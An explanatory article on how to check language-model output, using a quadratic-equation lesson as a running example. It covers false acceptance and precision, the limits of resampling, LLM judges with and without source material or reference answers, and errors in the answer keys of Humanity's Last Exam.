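# Checking language-model output with reference answers and checkable tasks

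## What does it mean to check a model's answer?

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a request, using patterns learned from an enormous body of earlier text. People use these models for many tasks, including solving equations, writing software and preparing teaching material. Many replies are right, but the wrong ones usually read just as smoothly, so anyone relying on a reply needs a way to check it that does not depend on how it sounds.

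To check an output is to apply a procedure that accepts or rejects it. Someone may compare the output with an answer known to be correct, a program may test it, or a person may read it. Increasingly, people have a second language model read the output, or ask the original model to review its own work. These procedures differ in how often their verdicts are right. They also differ in how much of the output the verdict covers, which is easier to overlook.

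### One lesson and five ways to check it

Suppose a teacher asks a model for a short lesson on the equation 3x² − 12 = 0 and gets this:

- An exercise: solve 3x² − 12 = 0.
- An answer key: x = 2 and x = −2.
- A worked solution: add 12 to both sides to get 3x² = 12; divide by 3 to get x² = 4; halve the 4 to get x = 2; the other solution is the same number with a minus sign.
- An explanation: an equation of this kind always has two solutions, because a negative number multiplied by itself gives a positive one.

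The answer key is right, but the worked solution gets from x² = 4 to x = 2 by halving 4 when it should take the square root. Halving works here only because 4 is the one positive number whose half is also its square root. For 3x² − 27 = 0, the same method gives 4.5 instead of 3. The explanation is also wrong, though less obviously, because 3x² + 12 = 0 has the same form but no real solution, and 3x² = 0 has only one.

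A reference answer is an answer that someone knew to be correct before the check and obtained independently of the model. An answer key is a set of reference answers attached to exercises, and a worked solution is a reference answer with the steps that lead to it. The model wrote the key and the worked solution in this lesson, so neither meets these definitions yet, and both still need to be checked.

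If the teacher finds the same exercise in a textbook, with the answer ±2 at the back, comparing the answers takes a few seconds and no algebra. The comparison would catch a key that gave only x = 2. But it checks only the final answer, so it would miss the faulty halving step. The teacher could catch that step by using a textbook that also prints the steps.

An external checker is a program or procedure outside the model that accepts or rejects an output. Here, a calculator is enough to confirm, without a textbook, that 3·2² − 12 and 3·(−2)² − 12 both equal 0. But a program that checked only the arithmetic in each line of the worked solution would pass the bad step, because 4 ÷ 2 is 2. The rule used in that step is wrong, and the error shows up only when someone applies the rule to a different equation.

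A mathematics teacher who reads the whole lesson will probably question "halve the 4", and perhaps "always". The teacher can also judge what a calculator can't, such as whether the lesson suits the class or follows the source material, meaning the text, data or instructions that the output was supposed to follow. Checking each lesson this way takes minutes, and a reader who skims may miss errors.

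A judge is a language model asked to say whether an output is correct or good. Like the teacher, it can process all four parts of the lesson, but at a fraction of the cost. Its verdict is also model output and may be wrong for the usual reasons. In self-review, a model judges or corrects its own output with no outside information. Whatever led the model to write "halve the 4" may well lead it to accept the phrase on review. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had language models check their own and each other's solutions, and self-review brought the smallest improvement.

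### When is checking easier than solving?

A check is useful only if it is more reliable than the answer it checks. This is often possible because checking an answer can be easier than finding it. For example, someone who doesn't know how to solve 3x² − 12 = 0 can still confirm that 2 is a root by substituting 2 for x and doing the arithmetic.

The AI researcher Jason Wei makes the general point in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. Sudoku is the standard example, because filling in the grid means trying many candidates, while checking a finished grid takes a moment. Like the running example, differential equations, which relate a quantity to its own rate of change, have solutions that are easier to check than to find. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) notes that courses teach solution techniques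 without justifying them, and that this does little harm because a student can substitute the proposed solution into the equation and see whether it holds.

Wei also points out that the asymmetry can vanish or reverse. Adding two 900-digit numbers and checking the sum take about the same work. Fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) adds two more examples. A real check of a translation means translating the passage again. If a model pulls one number out of an irregular table in one of a million PDF files, the checker has to open the file and find the number. Lu and colleagues similarly found that checking by language models brought larger gains on Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics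 than on questions of factual recall, where the checker needs much the same knowledge as the solver.

NP is the class of problems whose solutions a program can verify quickly. Whether every such problem can also be solved quickly is the P versus NP question, which The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still listed as unsolved in late November. Most researchers expect the answer to be no, but that wouldn't show that checking is easier than solving in general, as people sometimes suggest. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that NP contains only problems already selected for being easy to verify, so the most one can conclude is that verification is easier than solving where verification is easy. The post's counterexample to the general claim is buying a fridge, because nobody can write down a test that a fridge passes exactly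 when it is the best one for a particular buyer by that buyer's own long-term values.

The objection seems right, even for a quadratic. Substitution into 3x² − 12 = 0 shows that 2 and −2 are solutions but not that they are the only ones, so a key reading "x = 2" passes the substitution test despite omitting −2. Ruling out a missing root requires showing that no other number is a solution. Since 3x² − 12 equals 3(x − 2)(x + 2), and a product is zero only when one of its factors is zero, x must be 2 or −2. That argument takes about as much work as solving the equation. A specification is the exact statement of what a checker tests, and "each listed number is a solution" is a different specification from "the list is complete." The same gap between the tested statement and the intended one occurs in software tests and formal proofs.

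Like Wei's essay, the explanation in the lesson is harder to check than a Sudoku solution. The word "always" makes it a claim about every equation of that form, and to refute it a reader has to think of a counterexample such as 3x² + 12 = 0, which nothing in the lesson suggests.

Preparation can make answers easier to check. Wei observes that an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and that a good set of test cases does the same for code that would be tedious to read. Someone still has to solve the problem or write the tests, but they only have to do it once to check thousands of outputs. In another of Wei's examples, preparation helps less, because a list of famous Dutch footballers is useful for checking responses to "name a Dutch soccer player" but does not settle every answer.

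Wei therefore proposes a "verifier's law", that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. A task is more verifiable when people agree on what a good solution is, checking is fast, many solutions can be checked at once, the verdict tracks real quality closely, and solutions can be ranked rather than only passed or failed. Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed and that most of these are easy to verify. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Wei also says, benchmarks that are hard to verify would struggle to become popular in the first place. The condition that the verdict tracks quality also matters a great deal, since a check can be fast, easy to run and objective and still pass wrong answers.

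### What is an acceptance worth?

A check can pass a wrong output (a false acceptance) or fail a correct one (a false rejection). For example, checking by substitution would accept the incomplete answer "x = 2" when x = −2 is also a solution. A program that compares answers character by character with "x = 2 and x = −2" would reject the correct answer "x = ±2". Both errors are common. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) mentions tests for computer code that miss unusual inputs, and checkers for mathematics benchmarks that recognise only some of the valid ways to write an answer.

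The false acceptance rate is the share of *wrong* outputs that the check passes, and the false rejection rate is the share of *correct* outputs that it fails. Users want to know how likely an accepted output is to be correct. This is the check's precision, the share of accepted outputs that are correct, and neither rate measures it.

Precision depends on the solve rate, the share of the model's outputs that are correct before any check. Call the solve rate p, the share of correct outputs that the check passes a, and the false acceptance rate f. Out of all outputs, a fraction p·a is correct and accepted, and a fraction (1 − p)·f is wrong and accepted. Therefore

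precision = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·f)

Suppose a check passes 95% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, and it is run on 1,000 answers from a model that solves 60% of its problems. The check passes 570 of the 600 correct answers and 120 of the 400 wrong ones. The user receives 690 accepted answers, and 83% of them are right.

On harder problems, where the model is right 10% of the time, the same check passes 95 of 100 correct answers and 270 of 900 wrong ones, so only 26% of the accepted answers are right. The check is as good as before, but a user who trusts it as much as on the easy problems will be wrong about three times out of four.

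Bringing the false acceptance rate down to 1% repairs this. Nine wrong answers get through in place of 270, and precision climbs to 91%. Working on the other error would have achieved next to nothing: if the check never rejected a correct answer but still accepted 30% of wrong ones, precision would go from 26% to 27%. With a fixed at 0.95, the formula gives:

| Solve rate | Precision at f = 0.30 | Precision at f = 0.05 | Precision at f = 0.01 |
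|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 99% | over 99% |
| 60% | 83% | 97% | 99% |
| 10% | 26% | 68% | 91% |
| 1% | 3% | 16% | 49% |

Acceptance by a check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by a/f. In the example that factor is about 3, which turns odds of 3 to 2 into nearly 5 to 1, but odds of 1 to 9 into only about 1 to 3. When correct answers are rare, an accepted answer is more likely right than wrong only if f is smaller than roughly the solve rate.

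In practice, f can be well above 0.30. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed the published verdicts of eight language-model judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. On average, the judges accepted 93% of the correct answers and 51% of the wrong ones. With those rates, the formula gives a precision of 73% at a solve rate of 60%, and 17% at a solve rate of 10%.

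*Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) describes an experiment in which accepting wrong answers did far more harm than rejecting correct ones on hard problems. Bae replayed stored attempts by language models at mathematics and programming problems, with solve rates between 1% and 9% and a budget averaging 16 attempts per problem. The study compared taking the unsolved problems in turn with favouring those that a related model had solved before. With an error-free checker, the second policy solved up to about 14 percentage points more of the problems. This advantage barely changed when the checker rejected 20% of correct answers, but it fell by about 40% when the checker accepted 2% of wrong answers, and to at most 0.6 points when it accepted 5%. Wrong acceptances do this much harm because a problem leaves the queue once any answer to it is accepted. If the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers,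 a problem that the model cannot solve has a 56% chance of leaving with a wrong answer within 16 attempts.

Two findings about tests for code seem to contradict each other because they use different denominators. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that weaker models produce more false positives, meaning that a larger share of their programs that pass a benchmark's basic tests fail a more thorough set. Iyengar reports that the false positive rate rises with a model's ability, from 1.5% for the small model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o on one such benchmark. Stroebl and colleagues divide the number of false positives by the number of programs that passed, while Iyengar divides it by the number that were wrong. A strong model makes few mistakes, but they are subtle and pass the tests more often. Suppose the strong model solves 90%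 of the tasks and the weak one 10%, with no false rejections. Precision is then 97% for the strong model and 88% for the weak one, even though the tests are about twenty times more likely to pass the strong model's errors. Because f depends on the model as well as the test suite, anyone who switches models has to measure it again.

### Why not keep trying until the check accepts?

Stroebl and colleagues showed that there is a limit to resampling, which means generating answers until one passes the check. Resampling is an obvious plan because it is easy to ask a model for another answer, but the answer that passes may still be wrong. More attempts raise the chance that some answer passes without changing the precision, which is the proportion of passing answers that are correct.

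Iyengar gives the exact expression for a single problem. If s = p·a + (1 − p)·f is the chance that the check accepts any one attempt, then the chance of ending with a correct answer after up to N independent attempts is precision × (1 − (1 − s)^N). On the hard problems above, where p = 0.10 and f = 0.30, that chance is 9.5% after one attempt, 23% after five and just under 26% after ten, and more attempts barely raise it. Forty-four attempts would include at least one correct answer 99% of the time, but the process will almost certainly have stopped before then, at an answer that was probably wrong.

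This limits when many tries from a cheap, weak model can replace an expensive, strong one. If the strong model's accuracy on a single attempt is higher than the precision of the check on the weak model's answers, the weak model can't catch up, however many tries it gets. Stroebl and colleagues tested this on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests as the check and much larger test suites to determine which answers were actually correct. Even assuming unlimited retries, many of the weaker models were less accurate than GPT-4o on a single attempt.

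Real sets of problems mix easy and hard ones, which lowers the ceiling further. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, Stroebl and colleagues estimated that 58% of tasks were easy, with a solve rate of 87%, and 42% were hard, with a solve rate of 13%. They assumed a false acceptance rate of 25% and no false rejections. Under these assumptions, 84% of the programs accepted at the first attempt are correct. Most easy tasks are accepted at that attempt, so 83% of the tasks that go to a second attempt are hard, and only 58% of the programs accepted there are correct. At the third attempt, only 42% are correct. With unlimited retries, the user ends up with correct programs for 72% of the tasks and faulty ones for the rest, a worse result than the 84% precision on single attempts suggests.

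Lu and colleagues use the difference between precision and solve rate, which they call verifier gain, to predict how much resampling will help. They tested it on 144 pairings of a solving model with a checking model, and the prediction grew more accurate as the number of attempts allowed per problem rose from three to ten. Verifier gain works well for comparing checkers, but for a mixed set of tasks it is better to treat it as an upper limit on how much resampling will help.

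Whether to retry at all depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In the Llama example, the third attempt adds more faulty programs than correct ones, so if a faulty program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the user should stop after two. Stroebl and colleagues ran the same comparison on real samples from four models. When a faulty program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for every model, and when the harm was great enough, it was zero.

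The ceiling disappears only when f is zero. Stroebl and colleagues count proof checkers as having an f of zero, which holds as long as the formal statement is the one people meant to prove. With such a checker, a false rejection only means that the model has to try again, and a model that is right one time in a hundred can still be useful.

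## Why does a known correct answer help?

Proof checkers can have a false acceptance rate of zero, but few outputs are formal proofs. Giving the judge a reference answer is one way to lower the rate for ordinary answers. People can also give the reference to the model that writes the material, before it starts.

A known correct answer makes the task easier for both a judge and a writer. A judge that has the answer to 3x² − 12 = 0 only has to compare the output with it, and a writer who has the solution only has to explain it.

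### What can't a judge find by rereading?

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, illustrate the problem with an example from RAGTruth, a collection of answers that systems wrote from retrieved passages, with errors marked by human annotators. A user had asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, and the system replied that its three passages did not settle the cost. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in any of three runs. When the judge also saw the passages, it flagged the reply, because the first passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, possibly rising to $500.

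The reply reads like a sensible refusal to guess, and it would have been correct if the three passages had contained no prices. A judge given only the reply would have the same text to assess in both cases, so it would give the same verdict in both and be wrong in one.

Information theory calls the general rule the data-processing inequality. If the passages W can affect the verdict V only through the text T that the judge reads, then

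I(W; V) ≤ I(W; T)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The verdict can't carry more information about the passages than the text did, however clever the judge is or however often it rereads. What the judge learned in training is a second source of information. It may know roughly what building work costs, but that doesn't tell it what these three passages contained.

Kumar and colleagues also added a program that looked for contradictions among an answer's own statements. False alarms fell from 12.4 to 4.3 per error-free answer, but the share of marked errors that the judge found also fell, from 65% to 30%. To calculate that share, they relied on another language model to match complaints to errors. The faulty answers contradicted their sources but were internally consistent, so the program had few contradictions to find.

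The quadratic is different because the equation already determines that x is 2 or −2. A judge that sees the equation has all the information it needs but must still solve it, which it may or may not be able to do. Greater capability can help here, though it can't make up for a missing passage. Rereading doesn't solve the equation, whereas a textbook's answer supplies a solution that someone else worked out and checked.

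### How much does source material help a judge?

Kumar and colleagues had three judges check 300 RAGTruth answers, 250 of them with marked errors, once with the source material and once without. They scored the judges with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a judge finds most of the faulty text and flags little else. Claude Opus 4.8, the most capable judge, scored 0.217 without the source. The lowest score with the source was 0.336, from a mid-tier judge. Opus cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest judge.

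The same thing happened on 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Judges were scored on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims they flag and the share of supported claims they leave alone, so guessing scores 0.5. The worst judge with the document scored 0.775, higher than the best judge without it, which scored 0.587.

The judge needs the right source material, but not all of it. On 166 of the RAGTruth answers, the judge was given only the three source sentences nearest each claim, which made up 11% of the source. It still found 98% as many errors as with the whole source, with slightly more false alarms. Passages from a different question made the judge flag more content, both correct and incorrect, and raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer, compared with 7.5 when it had the true source.

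Some of the other results were weaker. The source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents, and it made the judge 7 to 11 points worse on two sets of translations out of English.

The authors, who work at the company Hosho, wrote down numerical predictions before most of their runs. Of the 81 they tested, only 32 met the criterion they had set, although 50 went in the predicted direction. They kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't yet check them. Most of the failures that concern the theory were predictions of exact quantities derived from it. The result to rely on is the plain comparison of judges with and without the source, which held up across several datasets, some of them scored directly from human labels.

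In a smaller, exploratory test, Kumar and colleagues compared giving a judge supporting passages with giving it a reference answer, using 500 factual questions that each had one right answer. The judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 with neither, 0.852 with the passages, and 0.919 with only the reference answer. With the reference, the judge accepted about 12% of wrong answers and rejected about 4% of correct ones. The 4% figure makes the method look slightly better than it is, because a correct answer to such a question often just repeats the reference. A reference can make a judge worse when many different outputs are acceptable, as with news summaries.

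### Can a weak judge with the answer beat a strong one without it?

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested this on questions where a wrong answer could have serious consequences. Nine analysts at a financial services company wrote 160 questions with full answers, spending about an hour on each. One asks how a two-year lease on some telephones should appear in a company's accounts. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an existing set of test conversations, and collected answers to all 200 from six language models. Human graders labelled each of the 1,200 answers three times, and the researchers set aside the 14% on which the graders gave no clear verdict.

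Five of the six models then served as judges. The judges had also answered the questions, so Krumdick and colleagues could separate the questions each judge was able to answer from those it was not. The table shows the results for two judges that had to pick the correct answer from a pair. The scores are Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the human graders, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

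| Judge | Its own answer to the question | No reference | Own answer as guide | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correct | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

GPT-4o judged well without a reference on questions it had answered correctly, and the human reference improved its judgments modestly. On questions it had answered incorrectly, its agreement with people fell to 0.30, and the human reference recovered nearly all of that loss. Consulting its own answer did not help on these questions, because that answer was wrong.

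When the judges graded one answer at a time, a human reference raised Qwen 2.5 7B's kappa over all the questions from 0.24 to 0.63. GPT-4o without a reference reached 0.47, although it is a much stronger model and had answered 68% of the finance questions correctly, compared with 46% for Qwen.

The study design probably exaggerates these gains, because the human graders used the same references as the judges and were told to treat each one as correct. Sharing a reference would tend to make them agree on borderline answers. But another comparison suggests that this isn't the main reason for the gains. Krumdick and colleagues also gave the judges GPT-4o answers that people had confirmed as correct. On those questions, the judges' average agreement with the human graders was 0.46 with no reference, 0.61 when they had the confirmed GPT-4o answers and 0.69 when they had the human-written ones.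 So most of the benefit came from having a correct reference, whoever wrote it.

This makes references easier to produce, since people can check a model's answer instead of writing their own, but they do have to check it. GPT-4 wrote MT-Bench's reference answers, and of the 40 that Krumdick and colleagues examined, 15 were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. One gave the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) as 0 instead of 3 because GPT-4 had dropped a minus sign.

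In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on a larger scale. They collected 1,000 questions in mathematics, logic and general reasoning, each with a reference answer, one correct response and one wrong one. At least two people labelled every response. Twelve models judged the 2,000 responses with and without the reference answers. Half the responses were correct, so guessing would be right half the time.

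The reference raised accuracy by 6 to 19 percentage points for eleven of the twelve models. Qwen3-32B went from 78.9% to 95.8%. If it errs at the same rate on correct and wrong answers, then on problems with a 10% solve rate, the share of its accepted answers that are correct rises from 29% to 72%. Qwen3-1.7B, one of the smallest models, scored 81.1% with the reference, higher than any model scored without it, including one with 235 billion parameters. Only the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, did not improve. It scored about 44% with or without the reference, so it could not reliably even compare two answers.

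Comparing an answer with a reference is easier than solving the problem, but it still takes some understanding. Judges on VerifyBench often rejected correct answers that listed the right values in a different order or left an expression unsimplified. A widely used program that compares mathematical answers by fixed rules did worse than most of the models, scoring 67% overall and 52% on answers in words. Even with the reference, Qwen3-32B scored only 72% on a harder set that Yan and colleagues built from cases where strong judges disagreed. In general, a reported match is more reliable than a reported mismatch. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) counted 5 wrong acceptances and 66 wrong rejections among 624 answers graded against references.

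Most of the judges in these two studies are now old, and current models can answer many questions that GPT-4o could not. A reference should help less on those questions. The problem remains on harder questions, where the newest models are themselves unreliable and no stronger judge is available. Evaluators often try to save effort by having a judge model label most of the answers and using a few true labels to correct its biases. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that no such correction can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more accurate than the model under test.

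### What does the writer gain?

A model writing an answer can use source material in the same way as a judge. Kumar and colleagues gave two models 500 factual questions from a dataset called HaluEval and varied the material provided with them. They scored the answers without a judge, counting an answer as correct if it contained or implied the dataset's own answer.

| Material given to the writer | Llama-3.1-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
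|---|---|---|
| None | 0.316 | 0.446 |
| Passages for a different question | 0.200 | 0.204 |
| Half of the supporting passages | 0.780 | 0.812 |
| All of the supporting passages | 0.926 | 0.948 |

The stronger model began 13 points ahead, but its lead fell to 2 points when both models had all the passages. The weaker model did better with all the passages than the stronger one did with half of them. With only irrelevant passages, both models had an accuracy of about 0.20, which was lower than with no passages. Adding three unrelated documents to the right passages changed little, so the drop seems to come from having nothing relevant to use.

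These questions have short factual answers, and a model that has the supporting passages mostly has to find the fact and repeat it. The experiment is therefore good evidence of whether a writer will state the right fact, but it provides very little evidence of whether the writer can explain one. A lesson also needs reasoning, and the form of the reference starts to matter there.

### Why is a worked solution better than a final answer?

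Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced the method of having a model write reasoning towards a known answer and then training it on the result, in *STaR*. They wanted to train a model to reason in steps without paying people to write out the steps. Their model, GPT-J, first attempted each problem, writing its reasoning before its answer. If the answer matched the reference, they kept the reasoning. If it didn't, they showed the model the correct answer and asked for reasoning that led there, a step they called rationalization. They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-J on all the reasoning they had kept, with the supplied answers removed from the problems, and repeated the cycle with the improved model.

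Without the second step the method stalls, because a model learns nothing from problems it never solves. Bayes' rule explains why the answer helps. Write x for the problem, y for the correct answer and r for a particular line of reasoning. Then

p(r | x, y) = p(r | x) · p(y | x, r) / p(y | x)

The denominator is the solve rate, so if the model solves a problem 5% of the time, learning the answer should make any reasoning that reliably reaches it 20 times as likely and should rule out reasoning that ends elsewhere. A model that reads a hint only approximates this calculation, but its reasoning shifts in the same direction.

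On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, Zelikman and colleagues trained GPT-J to 68.8% accuracy without rationalization and 72.5% with it. GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger, scored 73.0% after training to give the answers directly. A single round of training with rationalization also raised GPT-J's accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1% to 32%. On school word problems, rationalization raised accuracy only from 10.1% to 10.7% and supplied reasoning for only 0.5% of the training problems. This suggests that a final answer is of little use to a model that can't construct the steps leading to it.

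The formula also implies that giving a model the correct answer doesn't favor sound methods over faulty ones that reach the same answer. Suppose a poor model makes 100 attempts at 3x² − 12 = 0. After reaching x² = 4, it takes the square root four times and halves the 4 once, and the other 95 attempts end in a wrong answer. Giving it the answer ±2 removes the 95 failures, but halving also leads to ±2, so the model should now write the sound method 80% of the time and the faulty one 20% of the time, the same four-to-one ratio as before.

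A correct final answer is weaker evidence of sound reasoning when bad reasoning can easily reach it. Checking the answer to a long sum rarely lets bad reasoning through, because a wrong step nearly always makes the total wrong. On a question with five options, however, a random guess is right 20% of the time. When Zelikman and colleagues tried more varied sampling in place of rationalization, it produced more correct answers that rested on incorrect reasoning, and models trained on those did worse. Even with rationalization, some of the reasoning that passed the filter only restated the question, and models can also invent steps to fit whatever answer they are given.

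A worked solution rules out many more mistakes than a final answer alone. If it reads "x² = 4, so take the square root of both sides: x = 2 or x = −2", a writer who follows it has no reason to halve the 4 instead. Krumdick and colleagues also used worked solutions for judging. Their references contained the full reasoning, and their graders had to fail any answer whose steps disagreed with it, even if the final figure was right. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found that models' marks for physics answers came closer to those of human examiners when the models had the correct solution.

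But the constraint covers only what the solution contains. The explanation in the example lesson included the false claim that an equation of this kind always has two solutions. A worked solution to 3x² − 12 = 0 doesn't contradict that claim, so a writer could follow every line of the solution and still add it.

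## When does a reference answer mislead?

Most of the gains described so far came from questions with one right answer and a correct reference answer. Kumar and colleagues also tried a task with many acceptable outputs, and the reference made results worse.

### When many different answers would do

Kumar and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash look for faulty sentences in 310 news summaries whose sentences people had already labelled as correct or faulty. The reference was a human-written summary of the same article. A summary leaves out most of the article, and two good ones can leave out different parts.

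| What the judge saw besides the summary | Balanced accuracy | Faulty sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.565 | 93% | 80% |
| Reference summary | 0.552 | 95% | 85% |
| Article | 0.769 | 84% | 31% |
| Article and reference summary | 0.618 | 93% | 70% |

The reference didn't help the judge on its own, and it removed most of the article's benefit when the judge had both. With neither text, 54% of the sentences that the judge flagged were faulty. The article alone raised this to 74%, but adding the reference lowered it to 58%, a loss of 82% of the gain.

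A sentence can be faithful to the article and still cover something the human writer left out. The judge probably flags such a sentence because nothing in the reference supports it. It is less clear why the judge relies on the reference when it also has the article. Kumar and colleagues suggest that comparing two short texts of the same kind is easier than searching an article for a passage that may not exist, but they did not test this.

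Almost all the harm comes from rejecting correct sentences. By the figures in the table, about 81% of the sentences the judge accepted were correct, whether it had only the article or both texts. But with both texts it accepted only 30% of the correct sentences, compared with 69% when it had only the article. An editor who published only what the judge accepted would lose more than half of the usable material with no gain in accuracy.

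On the single-answer questions from the same study, by contrast, the reference alone helped the judge more than the supporting passages did, and adding it to the passages raised balanced accuracy by about another 0.05 in each of three runs. The summary result also held in two repeat runs. However, it rests on one judge and one dataset, and another language model decided which complaints matched which labelled sentences. The explanation would apply to any task where good outputs can differ. One teacher might explain the two roots of 3x² − 12 = 0 by factoring and another by drawing the graph, and a judge given the first explanation as its reference may mark down the second for not mentioning factors.

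For such tasks, giving the judge the source material and a list of requirements works better than giving it a sample of good work. In a separate test on answers written from retrieved passages, stating the requirements cut false alarms by 3.59 per error-free answer, more than any other input Kumar and colleagues varied. Numbering the source sentences and making the judge cite one for each error it reported brought a smaller reduction, from 3.36 to 2.88.

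### When the judge overrules the reference

A judge may also have the right kind of reference and not use it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) took factual questions from four datasets, replaced the reference answers with wrong ones, and tested whether thirteen judges would grade by the replacements. Each question came with two candidate answers, one agreeing with the original reference and one with the replacement. A judge that follows the reference it is given should accept the answer that agrees with the replacement and reject the other.

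There were two main kinds of swap. A random swap used another answer of the same type from the same dataset. On a question about the best goalkeeper, for example, it replaced Gianluigi Buffon with Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. For a plausible swap, GPT-5 supplied a believable wrong answer, which for the same question was the goalkeeper Jens Lehmann. The table shows the accuracy of five of the judges on SciQ, a set of science questions.

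| Judge | Before random swap | After | Before plausible swap | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 92.0% | 78.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen-3-30B-think | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

After the swap, a judge that rejected everything would score 50%, and one that ignored the reference and graded perfectly from its own knowledge would score 0%. Across the judges, scores dropped most on answers that matched the new reference, which the judges often rejected. Those rejections alone could not bring a score below 50%, so Llama, at 36.2%, must also have accepted more than a quarter of the answers that contradicted the reference.

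The judges were able to make the comparison, since the drop in accuracy almost disappeared when Lee and colleagues used a judge's own wrong answer as the replacement. The drop was larger when the replacement was a famous person, and larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly. These results suggest that the drop comes from a conflict between the replacement and what the judge learned in training.

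Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capability does not solve the problem. This holds for size, since larger Llama and Qwen models did not reliably do better, but the problem seems to be much smaller in reasoning models. On the random swaps, the version of Qwen-3-30B that reasons before answering lost 14 points, compared with 49 for the ordinary version, and GPT-5 lost about two. Asking GPT-4o, an older model, to reason increased its drop on the SciQ random swaps from 49 points to 66, whereas a firmer instruction reduced it to 34.

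Lee and colleagues argue that a judge is wrong to ignore even an absurd reference, because it is supposed to grade against the reference it has, and a dataset may contain facts that have changed since the judge's training or that are false on purpose. But in an ordinary answer key, the reference answer "Joyce John II" would be a data-entry error, and a judge that passed every answer naming him would be a poor safeguard against wrong answers.

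Whether the judge should defer to the answer key depends on how often the key is wrong. Suppose the judge on its own would answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and its mistakes are unrelated to those in the key. If the key is wrong on 20 questions, the judge will be right and the key wrong on about 18, while the key will be right and the judge wrong on about 98, so the judge should defer. If the key is wrong on 200 questions, those figures become about 180 and 80, and deferring does more harm than good.

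It is better for the judge to report separately whether the output matches the reference and whether the reference looks wrong. With a single verdict, readers can't tell whether the output or the reference needs attention. When the answers are simple enough, a program can do the matching, since outside knowledge of the subject won't affect its result.

References probably do less harm in everyday use than the swap experiment suggests. In the study by Krumdick and colleagues, GPT-4o used genuine references well even on questions it had answered wrongly. A true answer usually looks plausible even to a model that did not produce it. But the readiness to defer to references on fast-changing facts is still a problem, because those references are the most likely to be out of date.

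### When the key is wrong

A wrong entry in an answer key looks like a reference answer but isn't one, because nobody can know a false answer to be correct. The best-documented case is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions across many subjects that AI developers use to compare models. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, the organisers ran a public bug bounty and removed every error that participants correctly flagged before they finalised the set in April 2025.

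The research company FutureHouse checked the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam against published literature and judged about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading, as The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported. Expert reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question, and the organisers had not required them to fully check the answers' accuracy.

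In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) reviewed the whole exam, using subject experts and repeated attempts by several models. They passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. A revision could concern only the written solution, and "uncertain" means that the reviewers could not decide, so these counts do not mean that three quarters of the answer keys were wrong.

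On questions where the wording or the answer key changed, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52%. Its score on the full set of text-only questions rose from 33% to 43%. Only the changed questions could have moved the total, so a gain of 38 points on them and 10 overall implies that they made up about a quarter of the set. Most of the other models' scores imply nearly the same fraction. The gains may be somewhat inflated, because models helped to flag questions and propose corrections, which could pull the new keys towards the answers that models tend to give, although human experts made the final decisions.

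Most of the faulty keys gave wrong answers, and few were vague or badly formatted. In biology and medicine, wrong answers made up 97% of the answer errors. One key listed damage to the brain's reticular formation as the cause of a complete oculomotor palsy, a paralysis of muscles that move the eye, but the oculomotor nerve's nucleus is in the midbrain.

A wrong reference answer mostly causes false rejections, because it fails every correct answer to its question and passes a wrong one only if the model makes the same mistake. The exam's published scores therefore tended to understate what the models could do, and the scale of the error was hard to see from the scores alone.

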